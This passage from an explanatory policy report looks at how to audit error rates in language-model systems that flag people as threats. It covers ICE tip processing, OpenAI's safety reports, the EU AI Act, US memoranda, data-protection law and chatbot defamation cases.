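An auditor without inside access can test a system that is open to the public by using paired inputs, such as the emergency calls that differed only in a person's race or religion. But an outsider couldn't do this on ICE's tip line, because sending false tips to a federal agency can be a crime. ICE would have to give the auditor a separate copy of the system.

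Outsiders can also test a system with made-up cases whose correct answer they know. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a test of more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but received no parental alerts. If the accounts were independent trials, the alerts probably work less than a quarter of the time in such cases. Although the test covered self-harm rather than threats to others, it measured missed cases without OpenAI's help. Outsiders can't measure wrong alerts about real teenagers this way, because only OpenAI knows whom it flags.

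Auditors can use logs to check the human reviewers. If analysts confirm 97% of flags after less than a minute each, their review probably isn't catching many mistakes. Logs can also show which other agencies received a flag and whether they received the correction.

Language models make some logs less informative. Just Security explains that under the rules for Section 702, a US law on foreign surveillance, an analyst who wants a particular American's intercepted messages must enter an identifier, such as an email address, which the system records. A language model can find the same person without that identifier and write its own follow-up searches. The log would therefore need to record the analyst's question, what the model read, and whom it returned.

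Successful appeals are the easiest errors to count, but they are the worst basis for an error rate. Suppose one in five of the 17,000 wrongly flagged people finds out about the flag, one in ten of those people appeals, and half of the appeals succeed. The agency would overturn 170 flags. It could truthfully report that it had overturned less than 1% of its flags, even though 85% of its flags were wrong. The people who win may also differ from the other wrongly flagged people, because appealing is easier with a lawyer and good English. If the agency starts telling people about their flags, successful appeals will rise even if the model hasn't changed.

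### When the model changes

The last audit may no longer be a good guide once the model, its instructions, the threshold or the data sources change.

The total number of flags can stay the same even when many of the people flagged are different. If the old and new versions each flag 20,000 people, the new one might drop 6,000 of the old flags and add 6,000 others. The auditor can find these changes by running both versions on the same saved files, then recheck a sample of the people affected. For this, the vendor must keep the old version available, and the agency must keep files that privacy rules may require it to delete. The auditor should also test a fresh sample, because saved files won't contain new slang or new kinds of fraud.

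An auditor has to check many flags to detect a small decline in precision. Checking about 140 flags from each version would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 5%. Detecting a fall from 15% to 12% with the same reliability would take about 2,000 flags from each.

### What OpenAI's safety report would need

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, which includes its 200 referrals to the police. According to Rijo, the company has promised anonymised examples, an account of how well its safeguards work, and "relevant data". It hasn't said which figures it will publish.

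Nobody could work out OpenAI's error rates without most of the following:

- The number of people whose chats the automated systems scanned, counted as people and not as messages or accounts.
- The number of people flagged, and how many of them reviewers dismissed, banned or reported to the police.
- The results of rechecking a random sample from each of these groups, by reviewers who don't know the original decision.
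- The results of the same check on a random sample of people who were never flagged.
- What the police concluded about each person reported, with "unknown" as a separate category.
- The dates on which OpenAI changed its models, thresholds or reporting criteria, with separate figures for before and after.

Calculating precision requires either a recheck of the flags or the police's conclusions. Calculating the false-positive rate also requires the number of people scanned, and calculating recall requires a sample of unflagged people. A count of reversed bans would be useful, but like any count of appeals, it would miss errors that people don't appeal. A count of adults who prove their age after OpenAI's age-prediction system wrongly treats them as minors would also be useful but incomplete, because some won't bother to prove it.

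OpenAI would also have to define what counts as a real threat. Bot Mutiny points out that the company hasn't defined the "warning signs" of violence that it looks for. A recheck could count a chat as a real threat if it contains a serious statement of intent to hurt someone.

The police may not tell OpenAI what came of a referral. Suppose OpenAI makes 400 referrals and learns the outcome of 150, of which 60 were credible threats. Precision could be as low as 15%, if none of the other 250 were credible, or as high as 78%, if all of them were. Reporting only 60 out of 150, or 40%, would hide this uncertainty.

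OpenAI could reasonably object to rechecking unflagged chats, because staff would have to read the private conversations of people who had done nothing to attract attention. It could ask for volunteers, but someone planning a murder is unlikely to volunteer, so recall may remain unknown. The privacy objection is much weaker for measuring precision, because OpenAI's staff have already read the chats they reported.

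### Published evidence on government systems

No government seems to have published an independent audit of a language model that it uses to label people as threats. In the closest example, the UK Home Office tested a language model that summarised asylum interviews and published its evaluation in 2025. The tool saved staff about 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the trial.

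The Home Office evaluated its own tool, so this wasn't an outside audit. The 9% also doesn't show how many errors would have changed an asylum decision. Still, the Home Office has published more about its tool than DHS has about the one that summarises tips for ICE.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act will require some of this testing in the European Union, but most of the relevant duties haven't taken effect. The Act's list of "high-risk" uses includes sorting emergency calls. In policing, the listed uses include assessing whether someone will offend and judging the reliability of evidence. In migration, they include assessing the security risk a traveller poses and helping to examine visa and asylum applications.

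Providers of such systems will have to manage their risks, build in automatic logging, and state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Organisations that use the systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the systems. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. The Act sets no maximum false-positive rate, so unless regulators insist on better measures, a provider could meet the duty to state accuracy with a figure that gives buyers little information about wrong flags.

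These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates that matter most for threat screening are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | A ban on predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new high-risk systems in areas such as policing and migration |
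| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI components already in the EU's large border and police databases |

An agency that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the new duties, as long as the system's design doesn't change significantly. The grace period covers a type and model of system, so the vendor could also keep selling identical copies. Replacing the language model inside the system would probably count as a significant change, but a minor update might not, even though it could change the error rate.

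The ban already applies, but it is narrow. It would cover a system that rated Peter Novak as a likely criminal purely because he is a young foreign chemist. It doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A police force might mistake the Nevada arrest for such a fact if nobody had checked whose arrest it was.

The Act also has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it only does a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A tool that translates tips might qualify for this exemption, but one that turns Novak's file into a description of his behaviour and how dangerous he is probably shouldn't. OpenAI's monitoring of its own users probably falls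 outside the policing category, because that category covers systems used by the police or on their behalf.

National authorities will do most of the supervision. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, but not systems "provided by" police or border authorities. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the exception as covering systems that these authorities use. The difference could matter if a police force buys a finished product from OpenAI. Under the regulation's wording, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a national authority would supervise the police, whereas on AKOS's reading the national authority would supervise both.

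Since July 2026, organisations that use AI have been allowed, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This should help auditors, because an agency would no longer have to rely on a model to guess people's race from their names. But the regulation only permits these checks and doesn't require them.

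### Accuracy under European data-protection law

Data-protection law applies to many of these systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. It also restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and rely solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the restriction might still apply if an agency's official makes the final decision but simply follows Novak's score.

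Police forces have a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, whose rules apply unusually directly to the errors that language models make. As far as possible, police must separate facts from personal assessments and distinguish suspects from convicts, victims and witnesses. If they pass on incorrect data, they must tell the recipients without delay. A summary that turned an anonymous tip into "keeps chemicals at residence" could therefore be unlawful. These rules wouldn't help Novak against an American agency.

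For chatbots, the legal duty of accuracy is clearer than its enforcement. In 2024 a task force of European data-protection authorities concluded that warning users about errors isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. The same year noyb filed a complaint in Austria because ChatGPT got a public figure's birthday wrong and OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. noyb's later complaint about the Holmen story is still unresolved after more than 20 months. Courts can act faster, as in September 2025, when a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group.

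### Testing duties in the United States

American civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who oversee it and, where appropriate, offer those affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't inspect the model can test it by submitting queries and examining the outputs. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using these systems, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

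The memorandum sets no maximum error rate. Agencies decide which of their systems are high-impact, and DHS says that neither ELITE nor ICE's tip-processing tool is high-impact, so it doesn't have to apply the memorandum's safeguards to them.

The memorandum also excludes national security systems. These used to fall under a 2024 memorandum and framework from the Biden administration, which called for risk and impact assessments. Just Security considers the two documents an important step but says they left agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight.

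President Trump rescinded them on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and forbids its use for unlawful surveillance. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which leaves each agency to decide how many wrong flags count as failure. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

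One provision that could make audits easier requires agencies to use contracts or other means to prevent companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency that enforces this would at least know when to repeat its tests.

The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a governance policy that follows M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date, and standard testing methods were due a month later. No public version of the policy seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum doesn't require officials to publish the policy, so they may have issued it privately or missed the deadline.

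Individuals have few other ways to force an agency to correct its records. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep accurate records, but it mainly protects citizens and permanent residents, and agencies can exempt many law-enforcement files. Novak, who is on a student visa, would get little help from it.

### Defamation suits

Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought the best-known US libel case over a chatbot to reach a ruling. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it produced a summary that falsely described the suit as accusing Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and didn't publish it.

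In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, giving several independent reasons. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he didn't believe the claim. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it had the greater degree of fault that public figures must prove. He also admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

The decision may not protect a company whose model causes someone's arrest. It came from a trial court, so other courts needn't follow it. Novak is a private person, an official might believe the summary, and losing a visa is real damage. He would still have to find out what the summary said and then prove negligence.

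In a case closer to Novak's, Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator in Maryland, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted after trying to join the Taliban. In 2024 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the court never ruled on whether Microsoft was liable. The activist Robby Starbuck settled a suit against Meta in 2025, so that case set no precedent either.

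Suing the government is harder still. The law that lets people claim damages for wrongs by federal employees excludes libel and slander. If an official copied a model's false statement into Novak's file, he couldn't sue the United States for defamation, even if a court found the vendor liable.

### The dispute over secrecy

Agencies have several reasons to keep their systems secret. Someone who knows which words trigger a flag can avoid them, and a published list of missed threats would show attackers what works. The files may reveal informants or intercepted messages. Vendors also treat their training data as a trade secret and sometimes withhold it even from the government.

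Measuring errors can intrude on people's privacy. The NSA has never said how many Americans' messages it collects under Section 702, and has argued that counting them would require analysts to examine more of those messages. An auditor who wants to read the files of unflagged people faces the same objection.

Critics reply that secrecy also hides failures and growth in data collection. According to Just Security, two earlier NSA programmes ended partly because of how much information they collected about Americans. If language models now let the agency collect far more, the public might not find out. The secret court that oversees Section 702 found that the FBI had committed "persistent and widespread" violations of the search rules, including searches about people arrested at protests. No court supervises the larger collection programmes under Executive Order 12333. Just Security argues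 that Congress should make agencies disclose how their models are trained, how they perform and how they affect Americans.

The agencies have a strong case for keeping trigger words, individual files and detailed accounts of missed threats secret, but a weak one for withholding overall precision and the false-positive rate. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that 85% of an agency's flags are wrong, while a legislator needs that figure to decide whether the flags should lead to visa refusals. An auditor can count the errors without access to the training data, though that access could help explain them.

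Inspectors with security clearance could examine the files and publish only the totals. The FBI findings are evidence that people working inside a secret system can uncover serious abuse. But the inspectors would need the power to publish unwelcome results and to choose their own samples, because otherwise the agency could show them its easiest cases.
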